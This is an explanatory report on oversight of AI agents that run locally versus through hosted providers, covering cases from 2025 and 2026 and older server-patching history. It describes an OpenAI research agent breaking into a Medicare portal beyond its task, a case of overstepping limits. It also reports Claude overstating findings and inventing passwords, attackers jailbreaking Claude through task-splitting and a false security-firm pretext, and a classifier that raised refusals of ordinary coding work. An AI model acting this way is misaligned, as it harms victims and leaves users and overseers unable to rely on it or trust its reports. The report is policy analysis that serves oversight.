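# Who oversees a capable AI agent that runs on a private machine

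## Four oversight tasks and four ways to run an agent

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by calling tools and taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. It continues until the job ends or someone stops it. Many people use agents through a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own servers. Such a company, called a *provider*, can watch for misuse, close accounts, investigate accidents and switch the model off, though it may do these things badly.

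An agent can also run without a provider. Some developers publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change, and free software supplies the agent's other parts. The person or organisation that sets up an agent and keeps it running is its *operator*. An operator with a good laptop can now run a capable agent that no company watches. The operator or a third party may then do the provider's work, or it may not be done at all.

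### The agent loop

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or move an email by itself. The software around it, called the *harness*, gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions on a machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose harness can run on the user's computer.

The same loop would sort an inbox. A user types "file my unread mail and flag anything that needs an answer". The harness builds a prompt from that sentence, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts about the machine, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final reply or a request for a tool call, in this case to list the unread messages. The harness makes the call with the user's mail password, adds the resulting forty subject lines to the prompt, and sends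 it to the model again. The next output might be a request for the text of one message, and the one after that a request to move it to the folder "Invoices". The loop ends when the model produces a final reply with no tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

Every action passes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place for a permission check. The check may still have gaps. For example, Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

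Codex sends the full history to the server that runs the model with each request, so every prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Once the agent has opened forty emails, the server has received the text of all forty.

### What each oversight task needs

*Monitoring* means observing the requests an agent receives and the actions it takes. A monitor needs to see prompts and tool calls but doesn't need power over the agent, although without the power to pause it, they can only watch. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on how outsiders could keep track of agents, distinguishes real-time monitoring from activity logs, since software can check each step as it happens without keeping a copy. Real-time checks suit clear rules because the software must decide immediately. For the inbox agent, "Never forward mail to an address outside the company" would work well, but "Use good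 judgement about what is urgent" would not.

*Abuse detection* means finding deliberate misuse, and one session often provides too little evidence. Suppose a thief has the passwords to five hundred mailboxes and tells an agent to collect every message about payments from each one. Any single run looks like office work. Only someone who can compare many accounts and has some reason to think one person is behind them can detect the theft. Abuse detection therefore requires a view of many accounts, information about who is behind them, and the power to refuse service. In this example the operator is the thief, and in general an operator who watches one agent closely can't see activity across many accounts.

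*Incident response* means investigating harm, limiting it, telling the people affected and correcting the cause. If the inbox agent deletes a client's contract, an investigator has to find out whether the user gave a careless instruction, the model misread it, or a hostile email contained an instruction that the agent followed. The investigator needs stored records for this, and *Visibility into AI Agents* gives that role to logs. The client also needs someone to complain to. An investigator may not be able to correct the cause, because a fault in a model is present in every copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company hosting a model can fix it for everyone, whereas a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, a company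 that releases open-weight models.

*Shutdown* requires less information than the other tasks but more power. It can mean stopping one run, which requires control of the harness or the machine; cutting off one account, which requires control of the service; or withdrawing every copy of a model, which requires control of every computer that holds the weights. A developer has that last kind of control only until it publishes the weights.

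### Four arrangements

In a *fully hosted* agent, the provider runs both the harness and the model. The user types a task into a browser and grants access to the mailbox. Everything else happens on the provider's machines.

Many agents use a harness that runs on the operator's computer, with the operator's files and passwords, and calls a provider's model over the internet. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect agents that have escaped human control, calls this arrangement "hybrid". Screenshots, keystrokes and local files stay on the operator's computer until the harness puts them into a prompt. Someone watching the network can see connections to the provider's addresses but would struggle to tell an agent's traffic from that of ordinary software developers.

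Only the harness of such an agent runs on the owner's machine, though people often call the whole agent self-hosted. According to *Where things live on disk*, a help page for the OpenClaw harness, sessions, memory files and settings are stored on the owner's disk, but messages to the model go to the provider's servers, and chat services such as Slack and WhatsApp store whatever passes through them. If the owner has connected the harness to a model from Anthropic, Anthropic receives each email the agent reads. The foundation behind OpenClaw receives too little data to monitor anyone's agent. The harness sends it a daily update check with the software version, operating system and processor type, and the owner can turn that off.

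A local harness can also call an open-weight model on a rented server. The operator may rent a bare machine and install the model there. The hosting company then handles the hardware and has no routine reason to read prompts. Alternatively, the hosting company may run the model itself and sell access to it, which makes it a provider too. It still has less leverage than a company with exclusive weights, because a customer who loses an account can use the same model through a competitor.

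Last, the agent and its model can both run on the user's own machine. *Qwen3.8-27B · GGUF (imatrix)*, by the Hugging Face user bowmanslayer, lists the few commands that connect OpenClaw to a model on the same computer, so that prompts never leave it. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that such an agent leaves almost no traces for an outside observer. They add that reports from people who dealt with the agent may be the only external record of an incident.

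| Arrangement | Who sees prompts and tool calls | Who sees the machine that runs the harness | Who knows the user's identity | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hosted | User and provider | Provider | Provider, from account and payment details | User: the run. Provider: the run, the account, and every copy of the model if the weights are unpublished |
| Local harness, provider's model | Operator and provider | Operator; the provider sees only what the harness puts in a prompt | Provider, from account and payment details | Operator: the run. Provider: the account or the model, but not a command already running on the operator's machine |
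| Local harness, open-weight model on a rented server | Operator; also the host, if it runs the model or inspects the server | Operator | Host, unless the customer pays anonymously | Operator: the run. Host: the server or the account, but not other copies of the model |
| Everything local | Operator | Operator | No AI company | Operator: the run. Nobody: other copies of the model |

The table leaves out the services that an agent acts upon. In all four arrangements, the mail company sees a login and a series of requests, and it can lock the mailbox. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes building on this. A bank, for example, could turn away agents that carry no identifier from a trusted source. The paper acknowledges that an agent can avoid this check by using a website the way a person does and never identifying itself as an agent. The paper also considers oversight by companies that rent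 out computing power, which could notice a very large fleet of agents by how much computing power it uses, but not an agent on a laptop.

### Hosts that cannot look

The table shows what a host can see by default, but a contract or a piece of hardware can reduce that. Under *zero data retention*, a provider processes a request and keeps no copy. According to Bolin, Codex resends the whole history with each request partly to support this, since the server then doesn't need to store anything between requests. *Visibility into AI Agents* found that cloud companies offered some business customers such terms, subject to real-time checks for abuse. A provider on those terms can still do some monitoring, but it has very little to give an investigator a month later and can't easily compare accounts over time.

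Confidential computing goes further by running models inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the server's owner cannot read. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, recommends Maple AI, which runs open-weight models this way. Maple's harness runs on the customer's computer, and Maple accepts Bitcoin, so a careful customer can also stay anonymous. Maple can close an account, but it cannot see the conversations that might give it a reason to.

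### What fits on a personal computer

Memory largely determines how many people can run a model without a host. A computer must hold the model's parameters in memory that its processor can reach quickly. People shrink models to fit by storing each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At four bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes (GB), and 2.4 trillion take up 1,200 GB.

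Those are the sizes of two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. The smaller, Qwen3.8-27B, needs 17 to 19 GB of memory in practice, according to Unsloth's set-up guide *Qwen3.8-27B*, which also shows how to run the Claude Code and Codex harnesses on it. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) tried the model on a laptop with 128 GB and on a small desktop machine built for AI. It drove a coding agent, navigated an existing code base, and wrote and tested a working file converter. It was slow, producing 15 to 30 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 74 for OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. With the default reasoning setting, it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle.

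The larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters. It uses about 4 percent of them for each token, which reduces computation but not storage, and its four-bit weights alone would fill the memory of nine or ten laptops like Willison's. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter article on the release, notes that few teams can serve the model themselves. Most users will therefore go to a hosting company. The two Qwen models differ less in ability than in size. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests of useful work, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, about the same as OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Luna.

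Developers keep releasing models that can run on a laptop. In August, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Meta's latest AI model wants to live on your PC* that Muse Glimmer, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters, can write code, use tools and recover from errors on a Mac or PC. In November a developer released Edge0-145B, which runs on a laptop at more than 80 tokens a second with a peak memory use of 29 GB, according to Edge0 (2026). That is 1.6 bits for each of its 145 billion parameters, so the software must either compress them very hard or leave many of them on disk until it needs them. Either way, parameter count has become a poor guide to whether a model needs a data centre.

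### Why people self-host, and where the tasks could go

Privacy is the reason that comes up most often. A law firm or a clinic may have documents that must not leave the building. Lee does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic with personal data. Tse and colleagues count local control of sensitive data among the benefits of open weights, along with use in places without reliable internet.

The comparison on cost is more mixed. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, compares subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month with the price of suitable hardware, for which 128 GB of memory is becoming standard. Someone on the cheapest plan would take a long time to recover the price of the hardware. But Ellis (2026), who runs a small software company, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that a professional graphics card paid for itself in two or three months.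 Ellis was using earlier Qwen models and still would not leave them unsupervised, because they fell into endless loops and made things up.

Running a model locally also makes the user independent of a provider. A provider can raise its prices, change a model, refuse a kind of work or close an account, but none of this affects a copy on the user's own disk. That independence helps a security researcher whose legitimate work keeps triggering refusals, and it helps a criminal equally. Privacy also helps both kinds of user, since it protects the clinic's records and keeps a provider from noticing the thief with five hundred mailboxes.

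If the provider is gone, its tasks could move to the model's weights, the harness, or the users. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and every copy of the weights keeps that training unless someone removes it. Maple, for example, offers a DeepSeek model without its cyber safeguards. The harness could take on some tasks through its *defaults*, the settings that apply unless the user changes them. It could ask before it deletes mail, keep a log of every call, or come with *egress control*, a rule enforced outside the model on which network addresses the agent's tools may reach. Users would have to read the log, notice that something is wrong, and know how to stop the run.

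## Hosted models: a spying campaign in 2025 and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so every prompt to one goes to a server run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners. This let the company find a group of spies among its customers in September 2025 and close their accounts. In June 2026, the company was also able to withdraw its newest model from every customer on the day the US government ordered it to restrict access.

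### The espionage campaign

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a harness that runs on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used it to attack about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers chose the targets and built software that gave Claude a series of tasks, such as scanning a network, testing a password or sorting a stolen database. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take.

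Most of the attackers' tools were open-source programs for security testing. These tools and the software that coordinated them ran outside Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic saw only the attackers' exchanges with Claude. It still saw a great deal, because the attackers had Claude analyse the material they stole.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers got round the training, at least for a while, by splitting the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate and by posing as a security firm testing defences. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but doesn't identify the signal. It does describe two patterns in the traffic, which it presents as evidence that the attack ran mostly unattended. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than people could work.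 Claude also took in much more data than it wrote, as one would expect if it was reading stolen files and not explaining things to a person. A provider can see both patterns across a long series of requests but would miss them in any single one.

Anthropic does not disclose how many accounts the group used or how investigators connected them. OpenAI has published more about this kind of work. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of ChatGPT accounts that asked for information about American officials and drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters common on the mainland, although people in Hong Kong typically use traditional ones. They worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Any one of these facts would fit thousands of innocent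 customers. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that OpenAI's investigators look for patterns of behaviour because a request to translate a text, change some code or build a website could be harmless or part of an attack.

Anthropic noticed the spying campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and gave information to the authorities and to other companies. It published its account on 13 November.

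By the time of the bans, the attackers had broken into a handful of the thirty targets. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown, but its examples show that an agent could do a lot within hours. In one, Claude took one to four hours to get from a first scan to a foothold inside the target's network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database, sort the contents by their value to an intelligence service, and create a hidden account through which the attackers could return. There is evidence that the group handed its access to other teams. Banning the attackers' Claude accounts did not remove hidden accounts on the victims' servers, so the victims had to find and remove those themselves.

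Anthropic is the only public source for all this. Its report contains no network addresses or samples of the attackers' code that defenders elsewhere could search for. The agent's record was unreliable because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work. The "handful" of successful intrusions is the number Anthropic's investigators could validate.

Even so, Anthropic could tell that one group was behind the attacks, because it had the prompts for all of them. Each target could at best see an intruder on its own network. Anthropic could also use what it learned to improve the classifiers that screen requests to Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no AI company would have held those prompts, and the thirty organisations would have had to discover the connection by sharing what each had found.

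### Account bans since then

The espionage case was unusually large, but Anthropic routinely bans accounts for misuse. It has analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

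OpenAI has provided recent evidence that this approach still works. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, announced bans on two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one originating in Russia and one in Iran. As far as published reports show, these were people using a chatbot, not agents working alone, but a provider would look for linked accounts in much the same way for agents.

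The Russian group ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It hired local staff who apparently did not know who they were working for, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the group connected through VPNs. It used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

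The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them produce campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports helped investigators learn about campaigns that had not previously been traced to Russia. OpenAI shared information about both groups with the authorities.

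The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly a hundred articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. The articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of the announcement, though the group may not have used ChatGPT for all of that time.

These bans show that OpenAI can connect accounts whose owners are hiding their location, but not how many similar groups it misses. It is also unclear how much the bans disrupted the two operations, since a front organisation with real employees can carry on without ChatGPT. OpenAI observed that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

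It can also use a different model. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI linked the people behind an influence campaign it had disrupted in 2024 to another campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. Each company had seen part of one actor's work, and OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published a detailed account. The same report describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with malware and fraudulent emails, and asked it how to automate more of the work with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open weights.

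The case most relevant to self-hosting comes from OpenAI's February 2026 report. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, which involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts and used locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI had learned about the local models only through the reports the user gave ChatGPT, and it lost that source of information when it banned the account.

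### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

The events of June 2026 involved a larger power than banning accounts, that of withdrawing a model from everyone.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

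The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Account and payment details do not establish citizenship. Anthropic therefore cut off all customers' access to Fable 5. Its other models stayed available.

Access ended the same day. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* (2026), the developer Simon Willison was sending requests to Fable at the time and recorded his last successful reply before the service began to return errors. Vercel, a company that passes its customers' requests to many models, also suspended Fable for all its customers. An agent mid-job would have lost its model at the next request, though any command already running on the user's machine would have continued.

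The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could use such methods to carry out attacks with the models. Bove also cites Politico's reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

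Anthropic disputed the reasoning but complied. It tested several other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that all of them could write the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could get it from other models during the shutdown. The government's worry was broader, however. A method that unlocks a minor ability may lead to one that unlocks a serious ability, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a way to bypass most of the safeguards on a model like Fable. The two sides differed over how much evidence of danger should justify a recall. Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process. The letter it received on 12 June gave no details of the security concern.

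On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than a hundred companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes the conditions, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

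During the shutdown Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies as they pass through the service. It blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic relies on records as well as classifiers. At Fable's launch it required customers to let it keep their data for thirty days so that it could investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. This partly reverses the zero-retention terms that some business customers prefer, and Anthropic acknowledges that the requirement has "real costs" with customers. A customer with strict privacy rules might reasonably move to an open-weight model, and Anthropic would have no records of how that model was used.

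### What the shutdown cost, and what it could not have done to GLM-5.2

Almost everyone who lost Fable had done nothing wrong. Anthropic described it as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Steptoe advised its clients not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model, because a team that had standardised on Fable had no warning and no idea how long the interruption would last. Few firms can have depended on Fable three days after its launch, but the damage would have been much greater with a model that businesses had used for a year.

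The new classifier caused a problem that was smaller than the shutdown but lasted longer. Anthropic had already set Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the classifier made the model refuse more often during ordinary coding and debugging. These refusals affect security professionals most, and a defender may run into them during an attack.

Sobhan reports that after the order, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. A company in Berlin or Paris that used a hosted American model now faced the risk that the US government would end its access overnight for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct.

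GLM-5.2 would have been harder to withdraw. Z.ai, the Chinese company that helped write the framework on open-weight risks, released the model's weights in the same month as the Fable order. If a government had discovered a similar weakness in GLM-5.2 three days after its release, it could have pressed Z.ai to close its hosted service and asked the websites distributing the weights to take them down. But anyone who had already downloaded the weights could have kept using and sharing them. People using the model for attacks would have had good reason not to install a new classifier.

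The same facts protected legitimate users who ran GLM-5.2 themselves, since no order to Z.ai could interrupt their work. Central shutdown protects people from a dangerous model but exposes them to mistaken or hostile orders, and an open release removes both the protection and the risk. How much anyone gives up by choosing GLM-5.2 therefore depends partly on how often a provider or government would use the power to shut a model down well. The Fable case is weak evidence of this, because the only published tests of the alleged danger came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result.

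### The Medicare portal breach

In the Fable case, the provider acted within hours of an order. OpenAI took nearly three months to report an incident that began six days later, although the agent was its own and it had access to the records.

The agent was researching medical spending inside OpenAI, without the safeguards that the company's public models usually have. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The Australian government has said the agent reached both public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent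 Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or left a way to get back in.

OpenAI developed and provided the model and operated the agent, so it didn't depend on another company for the evidence. Yet its security team documented the breach only after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it had done by 12 August, almost eight weeks after the breach. OpenAI first told someone in Australia four weeks later, on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips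 from the public.

The government caused some of the remaining delay. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. The agency's security staff began testing the claim on 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. By then about 92 days had passed since the intrusion, and OpenAI accounted for 83 of them. Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long".

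A provider with access to prompts and tool calls therefore still needs someone to check them, and OpenAI was running so many agents that a break-in at a government website went unreported for weeks. Its staff eventually used the stored records to find the breach, work out what the agent had done and send the victim a fairly precise description. If a private operator's agent had broken into the portal, the evidence might have been on one laptop, with nobody under pressure to search it. Services Australia might then never have learned of the weakness, since it appears to have found out from OpenAI's email.

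OpenAI also controlled only its own systems. It could stop the agent and explain how the agent had got in, but it could not repair the portal. Services Australia had to do that, and by 14 September its staff were securing the system while still checking whether the report was true.

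## Exchange and SharePoint: who patched and cleaned up self-hosted servers

Services Australia had to repair its own portal, and every organisation that runs server software on its own machines is in a similar position. The vendor writes the software and its security fixes, but the customer has to install the fixes, monitor the machine and remove any intruders. This arrangement is decades older than AI agents, so there is much more evidence about how well it works.

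Microsoft sells Exchange, which handles email, and SharePoint, which stores shared documents, both as *on-premises* software that runs on the customer's own servers and as online services. This allows a fairly direct comparison between self-hosting and hosting by the vendor. Attackers broke into huge numbers of on-premises Exchange servers in 2021 and into on-premises SharePoint servers in 2025. Neither attack affected the online services.

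### The Exchange attacks of 2021

In January 2021, hackers began using four flaws in Exchange Server for which no patch existed. Together, the flaws let a stranger on the internet get past the login, write files to the server and run commands on it. An FBI affidavit that the court released with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) cites public reports that the hackers began with valuable intelligence targets in the United States and later seemed to attack every Exchange server they could find. Microsoft attributed the early attacks to Hafnium, a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state.

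The hackers typically left behind a *web shell*, a small script that accepts commands over the internet. A web shell does not depend on the flaw that let the hackers in, so it keeps working after the owner patches that flaw.

Microsoft announced the flaws and released patches on 2 March. A patch also helps attackers, who can study what it changes and work out how to break into servers that lack it. Over the next three weeks, many other groups began exploiting the flaws, including ransomware gangs. The affidavit cites an estimate that hackers compromised the servers of at least 60,000 Microsoft customers worldwide.

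Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) says that small and medium-sized businesses were the most frequent users of on-premises Exchange servers. Microsoft tracked their progress in patching with RiskIQ, a firm that scans the internet for exposed machines. Duo's *Number of Exchange Servers Vulnerable to ProxyLogon Declines* gives RiskIQ's count of vulnerable servers for 14 March, and Cimpanu's *Microsoft: 92% of all Exchange servers have been patched…* (2021) reports the progress made three weeks after the announcement.

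| Date in 2021 | Exchange servers still open to attack | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nearly 400,000, meaning all of them | Microsoft |
| 9 March | Just over 100,000 | Microsoft |
| 12 March | About 82,000 | Microsoft |
| 14 March | 69,548 | Duo |
| About 23 March | About 30,000 | Cimpanu |

These counts may be somewhat low. Shadowserver (2021), a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, also looked up servers by their domain names, which finds some that a scan of numerical addresses misses. It found 86,138 addresses with a vulnerable Exchange server at some point between 16 and 23 March. That is far more than RiskIQ found, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because owners patched some of the servers during that week.

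Even so, owners patched unusually quickly. Cimpanu compares the 92 percent they reached in three weeks with an equally dangerous Exchange flaw from 2020, which only 39 percent had patched after eight months. Owners had a lot of help in 2021. Microsoft wrote patches even for old versions it no longer supported and, after pressure from the White House, released a tool that applied a temporary fix in one click. Newspapers covered the attacks for weeks. Yet about 30,000 servers were still vulnerable, some 10,000 of them in the United States. Microsoft had no way to install the fix on a server whose owner did nothing.

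### Patched servers with intruders still inside

The table shows how many servers a new attacker could enter, not how many already had an intruder. Patching does not remove an intruder, so Shadowserver tested servers for working web shells, including servers their owners had since patched. Between 26 and 31 March, it found working web shells at 34,647 addresses in 205 countries.

That number probably includes some *honeypots*, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers. Honeypots imitate web shells in many places at once, and Shadowserver found about seven web shells per address. But it also routinely saw two or three on real servers, probably installed by different groups.

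Some intruders had already stolen passwords that would let them return without a web shell. Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021) describes a group that copied the passwords stored on each server before it installed ransomware. It copied passwords from many more servers than it held to ransom, so it could return to the others later. The owners of those other servers needed to change every password on the machine as well as install the patch.

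In another case, the criminals behind a network called Lemon Duck broke into a server that already had another group's web shell. They removed their rival's files and then used a legitimate clean-up script to close one of the flaws. A scan for that flaw would have counted the server as safe, although criminals controlled it. Only someone who examined the machine could have discovered this, and many small businesses had nobody who could do that.

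### The FBI deletes the web shells

Owners in the United States removed web shells from thousands of computers during March, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. The FBI and the national cybersecurity agency, CISA, had already run a public awareness campaign. An FBI agent argued in the affidavit that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to act. Each web shell had its own file name and location, which made it hard to find, and some owners lacked the technical skill to remove it.

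The FBI therefore asked a federal court in Texas for permission to remove the web shells itself. It relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets a single magistrate judge authorise remote searches across the country in investigations of unauthorised damage to computers in five or more court districts. The FBI argued that a web shell damages a server by impairing its integrity, and that it could seize the script as evidence and a tool of crime by copying it and deleting the original.

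FBI staff entered a password into each web shell, saved a copy as evidence, and sent a command that made the server delete the web shell. They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. The warrant gave them fourteen days from 9 April. On 13 April, the Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had removed the web shells from hundreds of computers.

The operation covered only the web shells of one early hacking group. The warrant did not allow agents to copy anything else or to change how the servers worked, so they did not install Microsoft's patch or look for other malware. If the owner had not installed the patch either, hackers could put a new web shell on the server the same day the FBI removed the old one. The operation also came late, because the hackers had installed these web shells before 2 March and had had at least six weeks to use them.

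The court let the FBI delay notice to owners for up to thirty days so that the hackers would not learn of the plan and change their scripts. Afterwards the FBI emailed owners with public contact details from an official address and asked internet providers to notify the others. Some owners may never have received the notice, and those who did still had to patch the server and search it for anything else the hackers had left.

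Iftimie (2021), a former national security official at the Justice Department, defends the operation in *No Server Left Behind*. Iftimie writes that the government had usually disrupted hackers by taking over the servers they used to send commands, and that this appeared to be the first time it had used criminal law to enter victims' own computers on a wide scale and remove malware. Iftimie thinks this was justified because many of the remaining victims were smaller businesses that could not match a state-sponsored attacker, the FBI probably had no quick way to reach them all, and a judge had reviewed the command, which affected only the web shells.

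Edgar (2024), a former government privacy official, accepts in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* that such operations have worked but thinks a search warrant is the wrong basis for them. Edgar points out that the judge hears only from the government, decides only whether there is probable cause, and has no duty to ask whether the operation could go wrong or whether it will achieve much. If Congress made some kinds of encryption illegal, the same reasoning could let the government delete encryption software from private phones. Edgar wants Congress to pass a law that allows remote clean-up only on hijacked devices, lets courts take independent technical advice, and requires an audit afterwards.

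Both accept that warnings leave some machines infected. In 2011 the FBI worked with internet providers to warn people whose computers were part of Coreflood, a network of hijacked machines. According to Edgar, the number of infected computers in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. That is a good result for a voluntary effort, but the computers still infected made up a large network.

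The FBI has since gone further than it did with Exchange. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had sent commands to home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The commands restored the routers' settings and blocked the route the hackers had used to get in. Owners can undo the changes with a factory reset. This help also came late, because the Russian unit had been exploiting such routers since at least 2024.

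### SharePoint in July 2025

The SharePoint attacks began with a mistake by Microsoft. In May 2025, a contestant at a hacking competition in Berlin demonstrated a way to take over a SharePoint server without logging in. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July but later confirmed that it had not worked, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Knew Of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed To Effectively Patch It*. Microsoft released an emergency update on 20 July, by which time hackers had reportedly breached American government agencies, universities and energy companies (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day*, 2025). The update for the 2016 version of SharePoint came a day later. Customers who installed every patch on the day it came out were therefore still exposed for almost two weeks.

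Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first exploitation attempts to 7 July and names two Chinese state groups among the attackers. It also describes a third group, probably based in China, that used the flaws to install ransomware from 18 July.

The hackers' script sent them the server's *machine keys*, secret values that prove data comes from that server. Someone with a copy of the keys can pose as the server, so an intruder could still have access after the owner patched it. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) therefore told owners to install the update, replace the keys and restart the web software on every SharePoint server. It also gave them searches for signs of a break-in.

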